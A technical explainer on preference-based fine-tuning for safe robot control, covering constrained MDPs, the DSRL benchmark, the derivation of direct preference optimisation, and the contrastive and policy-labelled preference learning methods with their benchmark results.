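# Preference-based fine-tuning for safe continuous control: trading task reward against safety

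## Safe control, preference comparisons and direct preference optimisation

Preference-based fine-tuning for safe control is a family of methods for correcting a controller that does its job well but dangerously. A controller is a program, usually a neural network, that reads a machine's sensors many times a second and sends commands to its motors. Reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error. The designer sets a numerical reward for progress, and training strengthens whatever behaviour collects more of it. If driving fast collects more reward, training produces a fast driver, and it does nothing to discourage dangerous driving unless the designer also quantifies the danger. Preference-based fine-tuning starts with the trained controller and a set of recorded behaviours sorted or ranked by safety, and shifts the controller towards the safer ones. Several recent methods adapt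 the mathematics of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a group at Stanford University devised in 2023 for language models.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a robot can obey a speed limit by never moving. An evaluation should therefore measure how much reward a method gives up for the safety it gains.

### A runner with a speed limit

A common test case is a simulated runner called the half cheetah. *Half Cheetah*, its documentation page in the widely used simulation library Gymnasium, describes a two-dimensional robot with nine body parts and eight joints. Twenty times per simulated second, the controller reads 17 numbers (positions, angles and velocities of the body parts) and sets the torque on six of the joints, each a real number between −1 and 1. This is a continuous control problem because the actions are real numbers rather than choices from a fixed list. The reward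 for each step is the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documents a version with a speed limit. Each step above the limit incurs a cost of 1, and every other step a cost of 0. The designers trained the robot for a million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and set the limit at half the top speed it reached. For the half cheetah, the limit is 3.2096 metres per second. Exceeding it doesn't break anything in the simulator. The limit represents the operating limits of real robots, which guard against mechanical instability, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) explains.

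Reward and cost therefore conflict by design. Ignoring the torque penalty and acceleration time, a robot running at its top speed of 6.4 metres per second earns a reward of about 6,400 over an episode and incurs a cost of 1,000. A robot that holds 3.2 metres per second earns about 3,200 and incurs no cost.

A few terms make this exact. The state $s$ is what the controller reads and the action $a$ is what it sends to the motors. The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, and a segment is a shorter stretch cut from it. The return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and $C(\tau)$ is the sum of the costs. Add a cost threshold $\kappa$, the total that still counts as acceptable, and the result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).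 Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state its objective, which in compact notation reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \bar R(\pi)\quad\text{while}\quad \bar C(\pi)\le\kappa ,$$

where $\bar R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ and $\bar C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]$ are the expected return and the expected cost over the trajectories that the policy produces.

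The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays at or below the threshold. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the source of the speed-limited runner, uses a more general form with several costs, a threshold for each, and a discount factor that gives later steps less weight.

With $\kappa=40$, the runner may exceed the limit on 40 of its 1,000 steps, which adds at most about 128 to the reward of 3,200. But the constraint applies only to the average cost, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 80 in the other half also satisfies it. That seems tolerable for a speed limit but much less so for collisions.

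The textbook way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and training looks for

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]-\kappa\big).$$

While the policy's cost exceeds the threshold, the multiplier rises and violations are penalised more heavily; once the cost drops below the threshold, the multiplier falls again. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) describes running these two optimisations together as unstable in practice. The process can oscillate or diverge, or end in policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward. The runner shows one way this can happen. A step at full speed earns about 3.2 more than a step at the limit, so the best policy sprints the whole way when $\lambda$ is 3.1 and never sprints when $\lambda$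 is 3.3. The behaviour the designer wants, 40 fast steps and no more, is optimal only at the value of $\lambda$ in between where both kinds of step score the same.

Keeping a policy's cost below a threshold is harder when training is offline, meaning that it uses only recorded data and never tries the new policy out. The algorithm must then estimate the policy's cost from recordings of other policies. Liu and colleagues point out that a low estimate makes the penalty negligible and the policy unsafe, while a high one makes the policy too cautious. A small estimation bias rarely matters much in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but it causes a violation when the cost has a hard threshold.

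Behaviour cloning sidesteps the estimate. It is plain supervised learning: training raises the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action in each recorded state, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. A faithful clone of all the recordings speeds about as often as they do. The obvious repair is to delete the unsafe trajectories and clone the rest. That discards everything the unsafe trajectories contained, including the information about which behaviour to avoid.

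### Comparing two drives instead of scoring one

A speed limit is easy to express as a cost function because checking it takes only one number and one sensor. Most of what people mean by careful driving is harder to write down, such as how heavily to penalise a late brake relative to a close pass of a cyclist. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a trained controller on safe and unsafe trajectories. They argue that people can more naturally say which of two drives was safer than rate a drive at 7.3 out of 10. If that is right, comparisons offer a way to convey safety without a hand-written cost function.

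The argument is plausible, but Verma and colleagues' benchmark results do not test it. They sort trajectories into safe and unsafe sets by summing the simulator's cost over each one and applying a threshold. This gives the experiment a known right answer, but leaves open how well the method would handle judgements from tired or inconsistent people.

Unlike a cost, a comparison also doesn't show how much safer one trajectory was than the other, or whether either was safe enough. For example, three pairs of trajectories with costs of 0 and 10, 39 and 41, and 400 and 900 all get the same label, "the first is safer". If the cost limit is 40, however, both trajectories in the first pair are within it and both in the last pair are far over it.

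To train on comparisons, most methods assume a statistical model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model every item has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers item 1 to item 2 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

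The model can partly recover how much safer one drive is than another, but only if raters judge the same pair many times and their choices vary. If they pick the safer drive in 73% of cases, the gap in scores must be about 1. A single label doesn't show the size of the gap. Repeated labels that a program assigns from a known cost don't show it either, because the safer drive then wins every time, whether by one unit or by five hundred.

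Preference comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, however much data there is. Only the difference $r_1-r_2$ enters the formula, so adding 40 to every score changes no prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general version as a lemma that two reward functions produce identical preferences if they differ only by a term depending on the prompt. A cost threshold depends on the absolute level, so comparisons between trajectories can rank a whole dataset without locating the boundary between safe and unsafe, unless somebody adds that information separately. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adds it by using a safe-or-unsafe label on each segment alongside the comparisons.

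### From comparisons to a policy

Rafailov and colleagues worked on language models, where each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a person preferred, and an answer $y_l$ that the person rejected. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. It first trains a separate network, the reward model, to assign scores that fit the comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. DPO optimises the same objective in one stage.

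It begins with the objective of the second stage. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly that difference is penalised.

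Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the task of minimising the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. Now define a new policy, which takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

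The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}-\log Z(x)$. The first term, averaged over answers from $\pi$, is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

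As a recipe this is useless, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

The reward of an answer is thus the logarithm of how much more probable the best policy makes it than the reference did, times $\beta$, plus a normalising term. The normalising term is still out of reach, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and the two answers share a prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two networks can compute. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make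 the recorded preferences as likely as possible yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big],$$

where $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the log-ratio of an answer: how far fine-tuning has raised or lowered its log-probability.

The DPO loss contains no separate reward model, and training needs no new answers from the policy. The policy itself defines an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a DPO-trained policy also serves as a reward function.

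A small $\beta$ lets the comparisons move the fine-tuned policy far from the reference policy, and a large one keeps it close. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two answers whose rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then picks the better answer 52.5% of the time with $\beta=10$, 73% with $\beta=1$ and 99.995% with $\beta=0.1$. $\beta$ has the same effect in the loss. To express a 73% preference, the policy must shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta=1$, but by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

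Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model can degenerate without this weight. In their experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the two-stage recipe.

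The direct preference optimisation loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Training can widen that gap by making the preferred answer more probable, or by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. For a controller, the preferred answer is competent driving or running, so a controller that stops producing it can no longer do the task.

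In direct preference optimisation for control, the state replaces the prompt and the action replaces the answer. The normalising terms cancel when comparing two answers to one prompt, but not when comparing two recorded trajectories, because the trajectories pass through different states.

### DSRL and its two scores

Most methods for offline safe control report results on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Liu and colleagues introduced. It has 38 datasets, one per task, with more than 75,000 trajectories in total. They trained several safe-reinforcement-learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost threshold, then pooled the trajectories and thinned out near-duplicates. Each dataset therefore ranges from slow, safe trajectories to fast, reckless ones.

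The tasks come from three simulators, with 21 from Safety Gymnasium. Five of these are speed-limited runs like the half cheetah's, with other bodies including an ant, a hopper and a swimmer. In the other 16, a simple point robot or a car on a flat map must reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive in circles. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) explains that the names give the agent, task and difficulty in that order, so in CarGoal2 a car heads for goals at the harder of two levels. In the goal tasks, according to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, cost grows with how deep the robot has strayed into a hazard zone, rather than counting steps. Bullet Safety Gym adds eight tasks with shorter episodes, in which a ball, car, drone or ant runs or circles. MetaDrive adds nine driving tasks on roads of three difficulties.

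Raw returns differ wildly between an ant and a car, so DSRL rescales them. For a policy with average return $R_\pi$ and average cost $C_\pi$,

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when the threshold is zero. (Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies the reward score by 100, but their results tables omit this factor.) A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is 1 or less. If the runner exceeds the speed limit on 60 steps and the threshold is 40, its normalised cost is 60/40 = 1.5, so it is unsafe.

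The same behaviour can count as safe or unsafe depending on the threshold. The runner with 60 violations scores 3 against a threshold of 20, but 0.75, which is safe, against a threshold of 80. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists 20, 40 and 80 as the thresholds used for Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. Published tables usually average over all three thresholds, and the runner's average over 20, 40 and 80 is 1.75. Over 30, 40 and 50, which Verma and colleagues use to check their method's robustness, it would be 1.57. Averages can also hide a failure. Three policies trained for thresholds of 20, 40 and 80, with costs of 28, 20 and 40 respectively, average 0.8, which looks safe, although the first policy exceeds its threshold.

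The normalised reward score can hide how much reward is lost to safety. A score near 1 means that a controller does as well as the best recording in the dataset, and the recordings come from controllers that were themselves learning to respect a limit. On the half cheetah, Liu and colleagues report a normalised reward of 1.00 at a normalised cost of 0.01 for the Constrained Decision Transformer, which generates actions to match a requested return and cost. A runner that obeys the limit can apparently match the best return in the dataset. An unconstrained runner could earn roughly twice as much by the arithmetic above, but this scale does not show the difference.

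Behaviour cloning gives the benchmark its baseline. The table shows averages over every task in each simulator, from Liu and colleagues' full results.

| Simulator | Tasks | Trajectories | Clone of all data: reward / cost | Clone of safe data only: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 8 | 14,498 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
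| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

Cloning all the trajectories produces an average cost two or three times the threshold. Deleting the unsafe trajectories first brings the average cost under 1 in all three simulators, but reduces the reward by about a quarter in Safety Gymnasium, a fifth in Bullet Safety Gym and more than half in MetaDrive. The safe-only clone still exceeds a normalised cost of 1 on seven of the 38 individual tasks, with the highest cost, 3.38, on CarCircle2. A clone copies imperfectly, and a small error can lead it into states that are absent from the safe recordings.

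On the half cheetah the trade is far better. The clone of all data scores 0.97 in reward and 13.1 in cost, or roughly 450 steps over the limit in an episode of 1,000. The safe-only clone scores 0.88 in reward and 0.54 in cost. BCQ-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to a standard offline algorithm, reached a reward of 1.05 on the same data, but its cost of 18.21 was higher than that of the clone of all data, which has no safety measure. Preference-based fine-tuning therefore has a strong baseline to beat on this task, because cloning only the safe data achieves safety while losing about a tenth of the reward.

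## Contrastive preference learning: from single answers to trajectories

Direct preference optimisation runs into trouble with recorded trajectories because each state they pass through has its own normalising term. One unknown, the behaviour of the environment, does cancel. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The fine-tuned policy and the reference policy act in the same environment, so the environment's factors drop out of the ratio between them:

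$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} .$$

A trajectory has a log-ratio just as an answer does, and computing it requires only the recorded trajectory and the two policies being compared, not a simulator. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) uses this fact to tune the goal input of a frozen policy.

The normalising terms remain. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) makes them equal in every state by constraining how often the policy visits each state-action pair, instead of constraining its action probabilities. The terms still do not cancel directly when the trajectories differ in length, because the longer one contains more copies of the same constant. A further step removes them, and the resulting loss gives the first action a weight of 1 and later actions progressively smaller weights.

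When transitions are random, a dangerous trajectory can also score well by luck. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody. The drive is fast and its recorded safety cost is zero, so it scores better than a careful drive. Training on that comparison makes the policy more likely to overtake on blind bends. A language model's answer involves no luck of this kind, because the rater judges only the words the model chose.

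*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) deals with both difficulties by changing the assumption about what raters compare. Its method, CPL, assumes that people judge a segment by the quality of its decisions rather than by the reward it happened to collect.

### Judging a segment by its regret

Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return it can expect after first taking action $a$ there. Their difference is the optimal advantage,

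$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The regret of a segment is the discounted sum of $V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ over its steps, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This equals the negative of the discounted sum of its advantages. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that human preferences follow regret. In their model, the Bradley–Terry score of a segment is the sum of its advantages instead of its rewards.

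The two scores differ most clearly when reward is rare. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 on reaching a charging station and nothing before that, with $\gamma=0.9$. It starts five steps away. In one segment it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps further away. Neither segment contains any reward, so a model based on summed reward gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret of the first segment is 0. The second lowers the future reward, discounted from the start of the segment, from 0.66 to 0.43, so its regret is 0.23. Most people would also say the second segment was worse.

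In the overtaking example, regret also doesn't depend on luck. $Q^*$ averages over everything that could have come round the bend, so overtaking has the same high regret whether or not a car appeared.

In an environment without randomness, the relation between the two scores is exact. For a segment of $k$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^kV^*(s_k)-V^*(s_0).$$

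The regret score thus adds the value of the state a segment ends in and subtracts the value of the state it began in. If both segments are whole episodes from the same starting state, their final states have no future value and their starting values are equal, so the two models agree. The choice between the models therefore matters most for short segments and less for Verma and colleagues' labels, which cover whole trajectories. Those labels still count driving as safe when it avoided an accident only by luck.

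*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people know the advantage function or can estimate it, and proposes a preference model between summed reward and regret that requires less knowledge. The labels in CPL's own experiments lend the objection some support. Hejna and colleagues computed them from a network trained until it succeeded every time, but found that theoretically equivalent ways of estimating the advantage disagreed in practice, and a person watching two clips has less information than that network had.

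### Why the policy is enough

CPL's central step is an identity between advantages and action probabilities. Consider a policy that maximises its discounted reward minus $\alpha$ times its divergence from the reference policy at every step. The constant $\alpha$ does the job that $\beta$ did for language models. In a single state $s$, the best choice of action probabilities maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^*(s,a)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

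This is the language-model problem again with $Q^*$ in place of the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\,Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Putting this solution back into the objective gives a maximum of exactly $\alpha\log Z(s)$. But the most that a policy can achieve from $s$ is, by definition, $V^*(s)$, which in this setting includes the penalties for divergence. So $\alpha\log Z(s)=V^*(s)$, and taking logarithms of the solution yields

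$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a).$$

A state's normalising term is its value divided by $\alpha$, and the advantage already subtracts that value. The normalising terms therefore don't have to cancel between the two segments, so the segments need not share any states. Advantages can now be positive as well as negative. An action has a positive advantage if the best policy makes it more probable than the reference policy did.

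To obtain a loss, replace $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy and put the result into the preference model. Write $h_\theta(s,a)$ for the log-ratio of one action, as in DPO, and $H_\theta(\zeta)=\sum_t\gamma^t h_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ for the discounted sum over a segment $\zeta$. With $\zeta^+$ the preferred segment and $\zeta^-$ the other one,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,H_\theta(\zeta^+)-H_\theta(\zeta^-)\,]\big)\Big].$$

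Hejna and colleagues call this a multi-step generalisation of DPO, which is the special case where each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state. Gong and colleagues use this form for reward preferences in PreSa, their method for safe control. Most of the CPL experiments use a simpler version without a reference policy, where training favours a more random policy instead of one close to a reference. The identity then becomes $A^*=\alpha\log\pi^*$, and $\log\pi_\theta$ replaces $h_\theta$.

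Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, and the summed log-ratios are $+0.6$ for the preferred segment and $-0.4$ for the other. The difference is 1.0, which multiplied by $\alpha$ gives 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.6225$. The policy thus implies a 62% chance of the rater's actual choice, and the loss is $-\log 0.6225\approx 0.474$. Before fine-tuning, both sums are zero, so the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693.

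These sums grow quickly with trajectory length. Over a segment of 64 steps, a total of $+0.6$ means that each recorded action has become only about 1% more probable on average. If a policy raises the probability of every action in a preferred episode of 1,000 steps by the same 1% and leaves the other episode's actions unchanged, the gap between the two sums is about 10 and the implied preference is above 99%. For long trajectories, a tiny change per step can bring the loss close to zero unless $\alpha$ is small.

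Everything in the loss comes from evaluating the policy (and the reference policy, if there is one) on recorded states and actions. CPL trains no reward model, because it never needs the reward separately from the advantage. It trains no value function either, because the value sits inside the policy's normalisation. An alternative would be to fit a network to the advantages directly and extract a policy afterwards. But valid advantages must satisfy

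$$\int \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}\,da=1$$

in every state, which is intractable to enforce on a large network with continuous actions. A policy network meets the condition automatically, since its probabilities always add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove for the version without a reference policy that whatever policy CPL learns is optimal for some reward function. With unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model, it is optimal for the raters' own.

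In the robot-arm experiments, the policy outputs a target action with a fixed spread around it, so the log-probability of a recorded action is, up to constants, the negative squared distance between that action and the target. Minimising the loss moves the targets closer to the actions in preferred segments than to those in the others.

This method is simple, but each label covers a whole segment. With $\gamma=1$, the value in CPL's experiments, the loss gives equal weight to every log-probability in a segment. If a 64-step drive loses a comparison because of one dangerous swerve, training also makes the 63 harmless actions less probable. Other comparisons can correct this when similar harmless actions appear in preferred segments, which may be one reason more comparisons per segment improved CPL on every task but one. Methods that learn a score also have trouble assigning credit to single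 steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that these methods fit their scores to whole segments but then use them on single steps, where they are unreliable. *PAWS* instead updates the policy with segment-level advantages, and it outperformed earlier preference-based methods on the paper's simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks.

### Many policies fit the same comparisons

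Contrastive preference learning is guaranteed to find the right policy only with unlimited data. With a limited dataset, the loss depends only on differences between the log-probabilities of recorded actions, and many policies share the same differences.

Hejna and colleagues give a minimal example with one state and three actions. Raters compare only the first two actions and prefer each half the time. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit these comparisons perfectly, but the second takes the third action 80% of the time, even though raters never evaluated it. For a controller, the third action represents all the torques and steering angles missing from the recordings, some of which will cause a crash.

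Labels from a simulator make this worse in one respect. They never conflict, so no finite gap between the segments minimises the loss. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, even if both segments become less probable.

CPL's remedy is to multiply the sum for the non-preferred segment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,H_\theta(\zeta^+)-\lambda H_\theta(\zeta^-)\,]\big)\Big].$$

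In the version without a reference policy, with $\alpha=1$, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both have a loss of 0.69 when $\lambda=1$. Down-weighting with $\lambda=0.5$ raises the loss to 0.88 for the first and 1.43 for the second, so the loss now favours the policy that stays with recorded actions.

The down-weighting does not fully rule out the bad outcome. With $\lambda=0.5$, training can still reduce the loss by lowering the log-probabilities of both segments, provided that the non-preferred segment's falls more than twice as fast. Hejna and colleagues also tried adding a plain behaviour-cloning term to the loss, but they kept the down-weighting, adapted from work by Gaon An and colleagues, because it performed best in their experiments.

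### CPL on robot arms

The 2023 experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark: picking an object from a bin, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded its attempts and cut out segments of 64 steps. They generated preferences between segments by using the fully trained network to estimate each segment's regret. The dense datasets compare every pair among 2,500 segments, or about three million pairs. The sparse datasets contain 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from 20,000 segments.

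The main competitor, P-IQL, learns a reward function from the comparisons and then trains a policy on that reward with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. A simpler competitor clones all the segments and then only the preferred ones. On the dense data, CPL succeeded in 66.6% of attempts, averaged over the six tasks, compared with 56.2% for P-IQL and 51.3% for the cloning method. It beat P-IQL on each one. Proximal policy optimisation, the online algorithm, averaged 59.9% even though it collected 3.84 million extra steps of experience. On the sparse data, CPL's lead over P-IQL shrank to about five percentage points.

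When the policy had to work from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels instead of exact positions, CPL did better than P-IQL on four of the six tasks with dense comparisons, and about equally well with sparse ones. CPL needed less computation in both cases. P-IQL trained four networks with 9.6 million weights in 16.5 hours on one graphics card, while CPL trained one network with 2.1 million in 10.2 hours.

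These labels satisfy CPL's assumption by construction, so the robot-arm results do not show whether people judge by regret. Hejna and colleagues ran a smaller test with human preferences on simulated walking and hopping robots, using 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset. They first trained a model to predict the rater's choices, then used it to label many more pairs. On one hopper dataset CPL scored 109.1 and P-IQL scored 88.6, but on one walker dataset CPL scored 48.3 and P-IQL scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker preferences did not follow regret, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. If this plausible explanation is right, safety inspectors' preferences may pose the same problem, since inspectors also work from rules planned in advance.

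The evaluation provides limited evidence about safe control for two reasons. First, none of the tasks has a cost signal for unsafe behaviour, so the success rates cannot show whether the arm hit anything on the way. Second, Hejna and colleagues tested the robot-arm policy in the simulator throughout training, averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints, and reported the highest average. A designer who may not run a controller until it is safe cannot choose when to stop training in this way.

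### Regret depends on who was driving

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that CPL's score is not really regret. The optimal advantage compares an action with the best one on the assumption that the best policy takes over immediately afterwards. The policy that produced the recording may have been much worse than that. Regret proper compares what this policy could expect to achieve with what the best policy could have achieved from the same state:

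$$-\mathrm{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the recorded policy $\pi$ carries on after action $a$.

A driver may have to choose between a narrow short cut and a wide detour. A skilled driver should take the short cut, but the recorded driver is clumsy and usually scrapes the wall there, so a rater prefers the detour. CPL's loss counts this preference as evidence against turning into the short cut, although the fault lay in the driving that followed. If the dataset also contains skilled drivers whom raters prefer in the short cut, the labels appear to contradict each other. Without a record of who was driving, the contradiction can only be modelled as random noise. Cho and colleagues call this problem likelihood mismatch.

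Their method, PPL, attaches to each segment the policy that produced it. It rests on a theorem about how much a policy loses by not being optimal. In the version without a reference policy,

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\alpha\,\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a),$$

where $\bar D$ is the discounted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ in the states that $\pi$ goes on to visit. Combined with the identity $A^*=\alpha\log\pi^*$, this turns regret into

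$$-\mathrm{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a)=\alpha\big[\log\pi^*(a|s)-\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\big].$$

The first term is CPL's score and the second is the correction, which is zero if the policy that generated the segment was optimal. The PPL loss uses the corrected score for both segments, with the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$. It raises the probability of preferred actions and also moves the trained policy towards the policies that generated preferred segments and away from those that generated the others. Computing $\bar D$ exactly would require running the old policies again from every recorded state, so Cho and colleagues approximate it from the next few steps of the recording.

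They tested PPL on the same six tasks with new data. One set of recordings came from policies with a 50% success rate, and another mixed recordings from these policies with recordings from policies with a 20% success rate. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks.

| Data | Clone of preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and colleagues, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
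| Hejna and colleagues, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
| Cho and colleagues, 50% policies, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Cho and colleagues, 50% policies, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Cho and colleagues, mixed policies, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Cho and colleagues, mixed policies, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

On all four new datasets, PPL had the highest average and CPL the lowest, below even a policy cloned from the preferred segments. On bin picking with mixed policies and dense comparisons, CPL succeeded in 1.2% of attempts and PPL in 59.7%. P-IQL did better than PPL on some tasks, including door opening in all four datasets.

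Mixed policies explain only part of CPL's collapse. PPL's lead over CPL is already 17 to 21 points when all the recordings come from 50% policies, and mixing in the weaker ones adds another five or six. But when Cho and colleagues reran CPL on Hejna and colleagues' original data, which also came from policies that succeeded about half the time, it averaged 64.0% on the dense set and 61.9% on the sparse one, within about a point of PPL. In the new datasets, Cho and colleagues also kept the steps after a task had succeeded, which Hejna and colleagues had cut off, and they say their preference labels may be noisier. CPL seems more sensitive to such choices than PPL, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

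The correction also needs the action probabilities of the policy that produced each recording, which many offline datasets lack. Where these are missing, Cho and colleagues assume that a deterministic policy produced exactly the recorded actions. The corrected score then reduces to CPL's log-probabilities with a different weighting, in which most actions count about twice and those at the start of a segment somewhat less. This score doesn't account for how good the recorded policy was. In their tests, the substitute reduced performance only slightly when the recordings came from policies of similar skill, but considerably when the policies were mixed. The DSRL datasets for safe control deliberately mix policies by pooling recordings from several algorithms.

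## Adding a safety cost to preference optimisation in language models

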